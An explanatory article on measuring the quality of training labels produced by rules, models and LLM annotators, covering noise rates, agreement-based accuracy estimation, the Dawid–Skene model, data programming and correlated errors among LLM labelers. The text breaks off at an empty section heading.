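# Measuring label quality in training data labelled by heuristics or models

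## What is label quality when a rule or a model writes the labels?

In supervised learning, a program learns a task from examples labelled with the answer. An engineer who wants a spam filter collects messages, labels each one "spam" or "not spam", and runs a training procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Formally, the procedure looks for a function f that makes the average loss (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) small, where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label, N the number of examples and ℓ a penalty for a mismatch. The formula has no term for whether yᵢ is correct. As Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) point out in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, training minimises the loss on wrong labels along with right ones.

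Label quality is, roughly, how reliable the labels in a data set are. People used to assign most labels, but much training data now has machine-made labels, assigned by a hand-written rule or another model. Usually nobody has a set of correct labels to compare them with. A *labeler* is any person, rule or model that assigns labels.

### Where machine-made labels come from

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, introduced the labeling function, a short program that labels some examples and abstains on the rest. In their example, the task is to decide whether a sentence that mentions a gene and a disease asserts that the gene causes the disease. One function looks the pair up in a database and labels a few pairs accurately. Another uses a rough heuristic to label many more pairs, less accurately, and a third combines the two. Each function returns 1 (causes), −1 (does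 not) or 0 (abstains). Because the functions overlap and sometimes contradict one another, a label model infers their accuracies from their votes and combines their outputs.

*Coverage* is the share of examples that receive a label. In the applications that Ratner and colleagues built, it ranged from 7.7% with seven functions to 53.6% with 146. Letting individual functions abstain need not lower the coverage of the whole set, because other functions may label the examples that one skips. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026), label quality rose on every data set when functions could abstain on uncertain cases, and coverage stayed complete.

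Distant supervision makes labels by matching text against a database of known facts. *Making Efficient Use of a Domain Expert's Time in Relation Extraction* (2018) describes its two assumptions, that every sentence mentioning two linked entities expresses the link and that any link missing from the database is false. Both assumptions fail easily. If the database records that a singer was born in Paris, the sentence "She gave a concert in Paris" is wrongly labelled as stating her birthplace. In *Manual Evaluation Matters*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2021) checked NYT10, a popular news data set labelled this way, and found that as many as 53% of its labels were wrong when counted by entity pair.

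Stricter matching can reduce false positives but increase false negatives. *Simple Large-scale Relation Extraction from Unstructured Text* (2018) reports a hand check of 1,000 examples under two matching methods. The older method gave 67% false positives and 3% false negatives, and a stricter one gave 1% and 39%. The total error fell from 70% to 40%, but the errors in the training data changed from mostly invented facts to mostly missing ones.

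Labels can get much worse when a rule chains several databases together. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, examined a public resource that assigns attack techniques to software vulnerabilities by following links from each vulnerability to a class of weakness, then to attack patterns, then to techniques. Coverage was high, with 88.3% of 39,156 vulnerabilities receiving at least one technique. But the labelled vulnerabilities received a median of eight techniques each, and 53% of them received the same one, which involves hijacking the path a computer searches for programs. One broad weakness class leads to dozens of techniques, regardless of what the particular flaw does.

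A classifier can also label data for its own further training, and these labels are called pseudo-labels. Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, trained a classifier on a small part of a set of 10,000 sky photographs, had it predict the cloud type in the rest, and kept only predictions to which it gave a probability of at least 0.95. Depending on how many labelled photographs they started with, they kept 35% to 67% of the predictions, and 95% to 98% of those were correct. Only 66% to 73% of the rejected predictions were correct.

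LLM annotators, which are large language models prompted to assign labels, are the newest source of labels and often the cheapest. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2024 and 2025 the same instructions for deciding whether a tweet reports a concrete cyber threat. Labelling 400 tweets with the model they chose cost under two cents. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 90% and depended more on the data set than on the model. The chosen model was right on 90% of tweets from the team's own collection and 75% of tweets from an older public one. The team suspected that the older collection labelled some tweets as threats that their prompt excluded. If so, part of the measured error is a disagreement about definitions, and a better model would not remove it.

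### Why gold labels are usually missing

A *gold label* is a label that people accept as correct when checking others. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends taking gold labels from domain experts or objective records, and keeping them separate from any data used to write prompts or train models.

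Cost is the usual obstacle to collecting expert labels. Experts in genomics or computer security are expensive, and, as Ratner and colleagues note, the definition of the task often changes midway, which makes old labels obsolete. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could assemble expert labels for only 1,207 of the hundreds of thousands of vulnerabilities on record. Anyone who could afford gold labels for the whole data set would train on those and would not need the rule. Pickler and colleagues tune their models on a validation set that contains wrong labels, because a clean one would require manual labelling.

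Gold labels, when they exist, are rarely perfect. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a human label is a noisy measurement of an underlying true label, affected by the item, the annotator and the circumstances. Kurniawan and colleagues had two specialists label 2,000 tweets and discarded the 103 on which they disagreed. This makes the remaining 1,897 labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the most debatable tweets from the test, so it probably overstates any labeler's accuracy.

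In some recent data sets, the gold labels are machine-made too. *How Many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) used one LLM to write and then screen both the training and the test examples, so every label is "a model opinion" and accuracy measures agreement with that LLM. A labeler from a different model family agreed with 96.5% of the 1,065 test labels, which is some evidence that the labels are correct, though two models can make the same mistake.

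### Counting the wrong labels: a spam rule

Suppose 200 of 1,000 messages are spam, and a rule marks a message as spam if it contains certain phrases. The rule marks 150 of the 200 spam messages and wrongly marks 40 of the other 800.

| | Rule: spam | Rule: not spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly spam | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Truly not spam | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

The rule labels 150 + 760 = 910 messages correctly, so its accuracy is 91%. Its *noise rate*, the share of labels that are wrong, is 9%. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only a fifth of the messages are spam, so labelling every message "not spam" would already be 80% accurate. The *prevalence* of a class is the share of examples that truly belong to it, so the prevalence of spam here is 20%.

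*Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that the labeler marks as positive, here 150 of 200, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of actual negatives that it marks as negative, here 760 of 800, or 95%. The probability that a spam label is right is a third quantity, usually called *precision*, here 150 of 190, or 79%. The do-nothing labeler has a specificity of 100%, but its sensitivity of zero shows that it catches no spam.

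The noise rate follows from the other three numbers:

noise rate = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

For the spam rule this gives 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.09. The formula can also be applied to other data sets if the rule's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a mailbox where only 20 of 1,000 messages are spam, the rule would catch 15 of them and wrongly mark 49 of the other 980. Its accuracy would rise to 94.6%, but only 15 of its 64 spam labels, or 23%, would be right. Accuracy on one data set is therefore a poor guide to label quality on another where the classes occur in different proportions.

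A *transition matrix* records the same information for any number of classes. It lists the probability of each observed label given the true class. For the spam rule, the row for true spam is 0.75 (labelled spam) and 0.25 (labelled not spam), and the row for other messages is 0.05 and 0.95. Some papers put the true classes in the columns instead, including *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026), so a matrix copied from a paper may need transposing.

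The rule's accuracy also depends on whether its abstentions count as labels. If we treat it as a labeling function that marks 190 messages as "spam" and abstains on the other 810, its coverage is 19% and its labels are 79% accurate. If the unmarked messages count as "not spam", its coverage is 100% and its accuracy is 91%. The rule and its mistakes on the marked messages are the same in both cases, so an accuracy figure for a labeler that can abstain means little without its coverage.

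### Random and systematic error

A *random error* is a wrong label whose probability depends only on the example's true class. A *systematic error* recurs on a recognisable kind of example. The rule's errors are systematic if, for instance, all 50 spam messages it misses carry their text inside an image, where it cannot find its phrases. Another labeler might miss a random quarter of the spam. Both labelers could have the same transition matrix, with 0.25 in the cell for missed spam.

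Much of the theory of label noise nevertheless assumes that labels flip at random. In the simplest model, every label flips with the same fixed probability. In the class-conditional model, the probability depends only on the true class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) contrasts both with instance-dependent noise, where the probability also depends on the example itself. De Juan and colleagues assume class-conditional noise, meaning that the observed label is independent of the example given the true label. They call this assumption standard and cite evidence that methods built on it work even when the noise varies between examples.

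The assumption is false for a hand-written rule, because the rule's probability of error on any given message is either 0 or 1. The 25% miss rate is only an average over the spam in the sample, and it will change if spammers send more images.

LLM annotators also make systematic errors, though these are harder to trace to a line of code. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media posts, LLM annotators chose the majority label too often, and classifiers trained on their labels predicted "No" reliably but missed much of what human annotators had marked. The wording of a prompt can change the kinds of mistakes as well as the number. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), LLMs marked names in news text, and different prompts produced substantially different mixes of errors, often with many names assigned to the wrong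 type.

### Correctness, consistency and fitness

Label quality can mean that the labels are true, that the labeler gives the same answer every time, or that the labels are good enough to train a particular model. A data set can meet any one of these standards but not another.

The spam table measures correctness, which requires gold labels. Consistency can be measured without them, but a consistent rule can still be wrong. Running the spam rule a second time produces the same 1,000 labels, including the same 90 wrong ones, so the rule is 100% consistent but 91% accurate. Reversing every label would leave it just as consistent but only 9% accurate.

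Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, tested a rule of this sort on 500 product listings, about half of which had a deliberately wrong manufacturer. The rule flagged a listing whenever the manufacturer's name did not appear in the product title. It caught every wrong manufacturer, but only 56% of its flags were right. For example, it flagged "SYMC Backup Exec" because the title abbreviates Symantec to SYMC, and it would flag that listing on every run.

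An LLM can come close to this kind of repetition. In a separate task, matching product records between two shops, Shrestha ran GPT-4o-mini five times on 200 pairs with some randomness switched on, and its answers agreed with each other 99.7% of the time. On the full set of 2,194 pairs, the same model missed about a tenth of the true matches. A majority vote over the five runs barely helped, since the runs seldom differed. High consistency may even be a bad sign. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models with higher self-consistency were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after controlling for benchmark scores.

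If an item has one correct label and a labeler gives it two different ones, at least one of them is wrong. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three LLMs each labelled arguments three times. Each model gave the same label all three times for only 81% to 89% of the items, so some of its labels on the remaining 11% to 19% must have been wrong. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) treats reliability as a prerequisite for validity in this sense. Repeated runs can reveal random error, but not a systematic error that recurs every time.

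Whether labels are good enough depends on their use. A company that only wants to know how much of its mail is spam could use the rule's labels almost unchanged, because the 50 misses and 40 false alarms nearly cancel, and the rule's total of 190 is close to the true 200. But a team that trains a filter on those labels gets 50 examples of spam labelled as ordinary mail. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide before labelling starts what level of agreement with gold labels their purpose requires, instead of using a customary threshold.

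Accurate labels can also fail to improve a classifier. Bou Dagher and colleagues accepted pseudo-labels that were at least 95% correct on average, yet training on them gave no consistent gain over a control given the same amount of extra training on the original labels alone. Most of the images that passed the confidence threshold were easy ones, especially clear skies, and few showed the mixed clouds that the classifier kept getting wrong. By contrast, the LLM labels in Kurniawan and colleagues' study contained many errors, but classifiers trained on 11,451 of them reached about 98% of the F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity and precision) of classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels.

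## How can accuracy be estimated from agreement between labelers alone?

The spam rule's sensitivity and specificity came from a table that listed the true class of every message. Without gold labels we can't build that table, but we can still run several labelers over the same messages and count how often they agree. If the labelers make their mistakes independently, these counts are enough to estimate each one's accuracy.

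### Conditional independence

Two labelers are *conditionally independent* if, among items with the same true label, one labeler's answer gives no information about the other's, including whether the other made a mistake. Their answers will still match more often than chance, because both follow the truth to some extent.

The spam rule catches 75% of spam. Suppose a second labeler catches 80%. Under conditional independence, both labelers catch the same 60% of spam (0.75 × 0.80) and miss the same 5% (0.25 × 0.20). But if the second labeler also reads only a message's text, both will miss spam that hides its text in an image, and the share that both miss could reach 20%. These shared mistakes bias the accuracy estimates.

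### The agreement identity

Suppose there are two equally common classes, coded +1 and −1, and each labeler is equally accurate on both. Let Y be an example's true label, vᵢ labeler i's vote and aᵢ labeler i's accuracy. The product vᵢY is +1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its mean is aᵢ − (1 − aᵢ) = 2aᵢ − 1. This mean is 1 for a perfect labeler, 0 for one that guesses at random and −1 for one that is always wrong.

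Since Y² is always 1, the product of two votes, vᵢvⱼ, equals (vᵢY)(vⱼY). Under conditional independence, the mean of this product is the product of the two means:

E[vᵢvⱼ] = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

The left side is the share of examples on which the two labelers agree minus the share on which they disagree, so computing it requires no gold labels. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) builds a fast estimator on this identity.

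Suppose labelers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the examples, labelers 1 and 3 on 66%, and labelers 2 and 3 on 62%. The mean products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Writing xᵢ for 2aᵢ − 1, we have three equations:

x₁x₂ = 0.48, x₁x₃ = 0.32, x₂x₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives x₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so x₁ is 0.8 and the first labeler's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give x₂ = 0.6 and x₃ = 0.4, or accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7.

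The accuracies also show how far to trust each combined label. The majority is right with probability 94% when labeler 3 is outvoted, but only 51% when labeler 1 is outvoted, because the two weaker labelers together provide only slightly more evidence than the strong one.

### Why three labelers, and why they must beat chance

The agreement between two labelers gives one equation with two unknowns, their accuracies. If their votes are coded as ±1, a mean product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, 98% and 75%, or 100% and 74%.

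The same limit appears when each labeler has a separate sensitivity and specificity. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count 2R + 1 unknowns for R labelers and two classes, made up of two error rates per labeler plus the prevalence. There are 2^R − 1 independent frequencies, one fewer than the number of possible vote patterns. With two labelers, there are five unknowns and three frequencies. With three, there are seven of each, which is just enough to fit the model but leaves none to test its assumptions. With four, there are six spare frequencies, which Walter and Irwig suggest using to check the model's fit.

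Even with three labelers, the equations have two solutions, because flipping the signs of x₁, x₂ and x₃ together leaves their pairwise products unchanged. Values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 mean accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, while −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 mean accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Ruling out the second solution takes outside knowledge, and the usual assumption is that the labelers beat chance on average. A single hostile labeler does no harm. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) explain in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that a labeler who always answers a yes-or-no question wrongly is as informative as one who is always right, but that the model cannot separate truth from lies if too many labelers are hostile.

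A person who knows the subject can often supply this knowledge with little effort. In *Interactive Weak Supervision*, Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020) showed people labeling functions that had been generated automatically and asked only whether each one was useful, meaning better than a random guess. Users answered these questions faster than they labelled individual examples. In the text experiments, it took at least 600 labelled examples to match the classifier built from 200 of these judgements.

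Labelers that are only slightly better than chance make the estimates unreliable. Suppose the third labeler in the example is only 55% accurate, so the true mean products are 0.48, 0.08 and 0.06. With 1,000 examples, sampling error typically shifts a product this small by about 0.03. If the last product is measured as 0.03, the formula gives x₁ = √(0.48 × 0.08 / 0.03) = 1.13, which corresponds to an impossible accuracy of 107%. Fu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples but grows with the fifth power of 1/x for the weakest labeler. Replacing a labeler that is 70% accurate with one that is 60% accurate can therefore make the bound 32 times as large.

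### The Dawid–Skene model

One accuracy figure per labeler is not enough when one class is rare. Walter and Irwig analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had independently marked each X-ray for pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lungs. Applying the agreement identity to their votes gives the first radiologist an estimated accuracy of 98%. But only about 5% of the men had the condition, so that figure is little help in estimating how many cases the radiologist misses.

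Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already proposed a richer model for medical records. One of their examples involved five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The model gives each labeler its own transition matrix, which this literature usually calls a confusion matrix. It has two sets of unknowns:

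- πₖ, the prevalence of class k
- θⱼ,ₖ,ₗ, the probability that labeler j assigns label l to an example whose true class is k

Given these numbers, we could estimate the true label of each example with Bayes' rule. The probability that an example belongs to class k is proportional to πₖ multiplied by one θ for each vote. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with two classes whose prevalences are 0.2 and 0.8. Two mediocre annotators choose class 1 and a better one chooses class 2. The score for class 1 is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and for class 2 it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability of class 2 is therefore 89%, although the majority voted for class 1.

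Conversely, anyone who knew the true labels could get the θs by counting. Dawid and Skene's problem is that both are unknown. They use expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between the two:

1. Start with a provisional label for every example, for instance the majority vote.
2. Treat the provisional labels as true. Set each πₖ to the share of examples in class k, and each θⱼ,ₖ,ₗ to the share of class-k examples that labeler j marked as l.
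3. Use these numbers and Bayes' rule to compute a new probability of each class for every example.
4. Repeat step 2, counting an example with a 70% probability of class k as 0.7 of an example in that class. Then repeat step 3, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

The X-ray data show how the result can differ from majority vote. For 76 men, at least two readers marked the X-ray positive. The first reader marked 11 of these negative, a provisional miss rate of 14.5%. Walter and Irwig started from such figures and maximised the same kind of likelihood. The estimated miss rate rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for the first reader, from 25% to 36% for the second, and from 16% to 25% for the third.

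This happens because majority vote treats a man as healthy if only one reader marked him as positive. The fitted model gives him about a 27% chance of having the condition if that was the first reader, who seldom raises a false alarm, and about 6% if it was the second. The readers who didn't mark these men probably missed some cases, so their estimated miss rates go up.

These estimates are rough. The first reader's miss rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, because fewer than a hundred of the men had the condition. The second reader looks the worst of the three, but Walter and Irwig note that the same votes could arise if the first and third readers made correlated errors.

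EM can also stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, note that the estimator's performance is hard to guarantee because the likelihood is not convex, and propose a two-stage algorithm instead. The model also treats all examples of a class as equally hard, so Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, extend it with parameters for each item, including its difficulty.

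### Data programming: when labelers abstain

A radiologist gives a verdict on every X-ray, but a labeling function often abstains. In data programming, Ratner and colleagues give each function i a probability βᵢ of labelling an example at all, and a probability αᵢ of being right when it does. In the simplest version the functions are conditionally independent and the two classes are equally common. The probability of a true label Y together with a set of votes is then ½ multiplied by one factor for each function:

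- βᵢαᵢ if the function's vote matches Y
- βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) if the vote is the opposite of Y
- 1 − βᵢ if the function abstains

Since Y is unknown, the probability of the votes alone is the sum of this expression for Y = +1 and Y = −1. Ratner and colleagues use gradient descent to find the values of α and β that make the votes on the whole unlabelled data set most probable.

The fitted model gives each example a probability for each class. Suppose a function with 90% accuracy votes +1, one with 80% accuracy votes −1, and a third abstains. The odds in favour of +1 are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, so its probability is 69%. The downstream classifier trains on the average of the losses for +1 and −1, weighted 69% and 31%, which keeps the uncertainty that a single hard label would lose.

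Ratner and colleagues prove that agreement can do this job if there is enough unlabelled data. With m labeling functions, a data set S is large enough if

|S| ≥ (356/ε²) log(m/3ε)

The average squared error of the estimated accuracies is then at most ε², so a typical estimate is off by about ε or less. The theorem also limits how far the downstream classifier can fall short of the best one of its kind. With 2,000 functions, the fewest this simplified version allows, an error of 0.1 requires about 313,000 examples and an error of 0.05 requires about 1.35 million. The number of examples grows as roughly 1/ε², the same rate as in ordinary supervised learning, but nobody has to label them.

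The theorem makes strong assumptions. Some setting of α and β must exactly reproduce the real pattern of votes and true labels, which rules out dependent functions in this simple version. Every function must also have an accuracy between 80% and 90% and a coverage between 30% and 50%. Ratner and colleagues call these ranges arbitrary but say they roughly match their experience. However, one of their own applications had a total coverage of 7.7%, so none of its functions could have met the 30% minimum.

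The votes must also contain everything that an example's features reveal about its class. This is often false, so a classifier trained on the label model's output can outperform the label model by learning from features that the labelers ignored. On a weather-sentiment task, Fu and colleagues found that their label model had an F1 score of 77.6, while a classifier trained on its output scored 88.9.

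### Triplets and matrices

Maximising a likelihood takes many passes over the data. Fu and colleagues avoid this by solving the agreement identity for three labelers at a time. They replace each abstention with +1 or −1, with equal probability, so that it contributes nothing on average. They also add a second, mirrored variable for each labeler to track how often it abstains. A labeler's mean product with the truth is then its coverage multiplied by 2α − 1. Coverage can be observed, so dividing by it gives 2α − 1, and from that the accuracy α.

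The same quantity appears in a theorem by Boecking and colleagues, who use it to rank labeling functions. A function that is 70% accurate and labels 40% of the data scores 0.16, while one that is 95% accurate but labels only 10% scores 0.09, so the less accurate function contributes more.

Ten conditionally independent functions form 120 triplets, and each function belongs to 36 of them. Estimates of a function's accuracy differ slightly between triplets, so Fu and colleagues take their mean or median. Using randomly chosen triplets without averaging lowered performance by an average of 23.8 points. The full method estimated the parameters 170 times faster than earlier methods on tasks with simple structures. It requires the prevalence of each class as an input, but this can also be estimated from the votes.

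Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, use all the pairs at once. They start from the covariance matrix of the votes, Σ_O, a table of how strongly each pair of labelers varies together. If the true label were visible, it could form one more row and column. The inverse of that larger matrix would have a zero wherever two labelers have no direct dependence. For the part that is visible, this leads to

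Σ_O⁻¹ = K_O − zzᵀ

where K_O is the labelers' block of the larger inverse and z is a list of unknown numbers, one per labeler, from which the accuracies follow. Wherever K_O has a zero, the corresponding entry on the left is −zᵢzⱼ. So the data again supply products of pairs, as in the three-labeler example, and an optimiser searches for the z that fits them. Because the known entries determine the rest, this is a form of *matrix completion*.

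The user has to state which labelers depend on each other, and for some structures more than one set of accuracies fits the data. Suppose labelers 1 and 2 copy from one source and labelers 3 and 4 from another, so there are in effect only two independent labelers. Only the four products across the two pairs are usable. If these are 0.32, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.30, accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 75% fit them just as well as accuracies of 98%, 86%, 67% and 71%. Ratner, Hancock and colleagues provide an automatic check that warns the user about such cases before fitting starts.

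### Learning which labelers depend on each other

Users who write dozens of labeling functions seldom know all the dependencies between them. In the original version of data programming, Ratner and colleagues let users declare these dependencies, for example by marking one function as similar to another or as a fix for its mistakes. In *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*, Bach, He and colleagues (2017) found that users of several working applications had declared none, although the functions clearly overlapped.

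Their method models each labeling function's output from the outputs of all the others, averaging over the two possible true labels. A penalty pushes the weight of every possible dependency towards zero, and the method keeps only the dependencies whose weights stay clearly above zero. This took 15 seconds for 100 functions, while fitting all the possible correlations together took more than 40 minutes. Adding the learned dependencies raised F1 by 1.5 points on average in the real applications. If only pairwise correlations matter, the number of unlabelled examples needed to find the dependencies grows roughly as n log n for n functions. This guarantee holds only if the dependencies are strong enough to detect and the functions give a better-than-random estimate of the true label.

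*Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (Varma, Sala and colleagues, 2019) starts from the equation Σ_O⁻¹ = K_O − zzᵀ but treats both terms on the right as unknown. If few labelers depend on each other, K_O is mostly zeros. The hidden true label affects every labeler, so zzᵀ has few or no zeros, but all its rows are multiples of a single row. Robust principal component analysis can use this difference to separate the two matrices. The non-zero entries of K_O then show which labelers are linked. On real tasks, this method improved F1 by up to 4.64 points over assuming the labelers were independent.

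The separation is guaranteed only with enough labelers. The sufficient condition that Varma and colleagues derive requires 41 labelers even in the easiest case, where each labeler depends on at most one other and all are equally accurate and equally correlated. That number rises to 164 if the most accurate labeler's covariance with the truth is twice that of the least accurate. Many projects have far fewer labelers, so they rely on the method working without the guarantee.

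*A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) describes a more direct method for hand-written rules, which infers dependencies between them from their source code rather than their votes. Two rules that use the same dictionary are likely to share its mistakes, and this is visible in the code before either rule runs. The method does not carry over to LLM annotators, because they have no readable source code that would reveal shared errors.

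### How much better than majority vote?

Majority vote is the obvious alternative to all these methods, and it needs no accuracy estimates. The table compares F1 scores, measured against gold labels that the label models did not use.

| Task | Labelers | Majority vote | Label model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question classification | 9 simulated annotators | 78.8 | 98.3 (Dawid–Skene) |
| Question classification | 5 simulated annotators | 71.8 | 90.1 (Dawid–Skene) |
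| Textual entailment | 164 people, 10 per item | 91.9 | 92.6 (Dawid–Skene) |
| Clinical trial outcomes | Rules, models and an LLM | 79.3 | 88.4 (data programming) |

The first three rows come from *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019). The annotators in the first row barely agreed, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.094 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), but Dawid–Skene still recovered nearly all the correct labels.

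Li and colleagues simulated all nine annotators in that experiment. Six were narrow experts, each always right on one type of question and unreliable on the other five. Of the other three, one was a broad expert who was wrong 5% of the time, one answered at random, and one deliberately gave wrong answers 80% of the time. Majority vote counts all nine equally, while Dawid–Skene can rely on the broad expert everywhere and on each narrow expert's specialty, and ignore the random votes. Low agreement therefore does not prevent recovery if some labelers are good and the model can identify them. But the simulation drew each annotator's errors at random given the true class, so the data satisfied conditional independence by construction.

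The human labels in the third row, which record whether people judged that one sentence follows from another, had almost the same level of agreement (0.0995 on a similar measure), but Dawid–Skene gained only 0.7 points over majority vote. Li and colleagues attribute the high scores to the task being easy for non-experts. With ten votes per item, most individual mistakes also cancel out.

The clinical trial data are a better test for machine-made labels. *Automatically Labeling Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Gao, Pradeepkumar and colleagues, 2024) inferred whether drug trials succeeded from sources such as LLM readings of publications, news sentiment and the sponsor's share price. Data programming beat majority vote by 9 points overall. Most of the gain came in the early phases, and it was less than 2 points in phase III, the last stage before approval. A supervised model that learned from human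 labels how to combine the same sources scored 90.9, only 2.5 points more than data programming.

Label models can also do much worse than majority vote. On the simulated questions, two of the other methods Li and colleagues tested scored 28.2 and 13.5. Fu and colleagues trained classifiers to find interviews with the politician Bernie Sanders in television footage. Training on majority-vote labels gave an F1 score of 58.0, while training on data programming's labels gave 8.7 because that version treated every video frame as unrelated to the next. A version that modelled sequences of frames reached 92.0. The researchers compared the methods using gold labels for a test set, so a user with only the votes could not have seen which one had failed.

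## What happens to those estimates when labelers share mistakes?

The three-labeler formula assumes that labelers make mistakes independently. Suppose labelers 1 and 2 are each 80% accurate, labeler 3 is 70% accurate, and the two classes are equally common. If labelers 1 and 2 were independent, they would agree on 68% of the examples (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose they use the same word list and agree on 90%, while labeler 3 works independently. Labelers 1 and 2 are then both right on 75% of the examples, split on 10%, and both wrong on 15%, compared with 4% if they were independent.

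The mean products are 0.80 for labelers 1 and 2, and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for each of the other two pairs. The formula gives

x₁² = 0.80 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.80, x₃² = 0.24 × 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.072

So x₁ and x₂ are 0.89 and x₃ is 0.27, which gives estimated accuracies of 95%, 95% and 63%. The formula treats all agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it overrates the two labelers that share a word list and underrates the independent one. If labeler 2 copied labeler 1, the formula would rate both at 100%.

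Shared mistakes can also inflate the estimated probability that a combined label is correct. When labelers 1 and 2 outvote labeler 3, the estimated accuracies imply that the majority is right with probability 99.5%, but the true figure is 68%. A team that kept every label with an estimated probability above 99% would keep 90% of the data set, and a sixth of those labels would be wrong.

No test on the votes could detect this, because three independent labelers with the estimated accuracies would produce every vote pattern exactly as often as these three do.

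### Do LLM annotators share mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger data set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

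Shared mistakes can bias estimates made by checking one model's labels against another's. Kim and colleagues used a single strong model's answers in place of gold labels to evaluate other models. Models weaker than the stand-in looked better than they were, because a wrong answer that both gave counted as correct, while stronger models looked worse than they were.

Models can also share mistakes in a specialised field such as law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

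### How many votes is a panel worth?

The rate of identical wrong answers is no use when there are only two classes, because two labelers that are both wrong must then agree. The usual measure is the correlation between their errors. If e₁ and e₂ are the labelers' error rates, it is

φ = (share both wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

For labelers 1 and 2 above, φ = (0.15 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.69. Independent labelers have φ = 0, and two labelers that are wrong on exactly the same examples have φ = 1.

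Suppose a panel has k labelers, each with accuracy p, and every pair has error correlation φ. The share of correct votes varies from one example to the next, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives its variance as

p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With n independent labelers, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent votes that would vary as much as the panel does:

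effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Labelers 1 and 2 together are worth 2 / 1.69, or about 1.2, independent votes. As a panel grows, its number of effective votes approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it. At a correlation of φ = 0.4, even a thousand labelers are worth fewer than 2.5 independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine LLM annotators from seven model families, all released in 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main experiment, each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three data sets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and used the most common human label as the gold label.

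On MNLI, the first data set, the average error correlation was 0.391. The nine annotators were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five of them were equivalent to 1.96 on average, so the other four added only about a fifth of a vote.

### The Condorcet comparison

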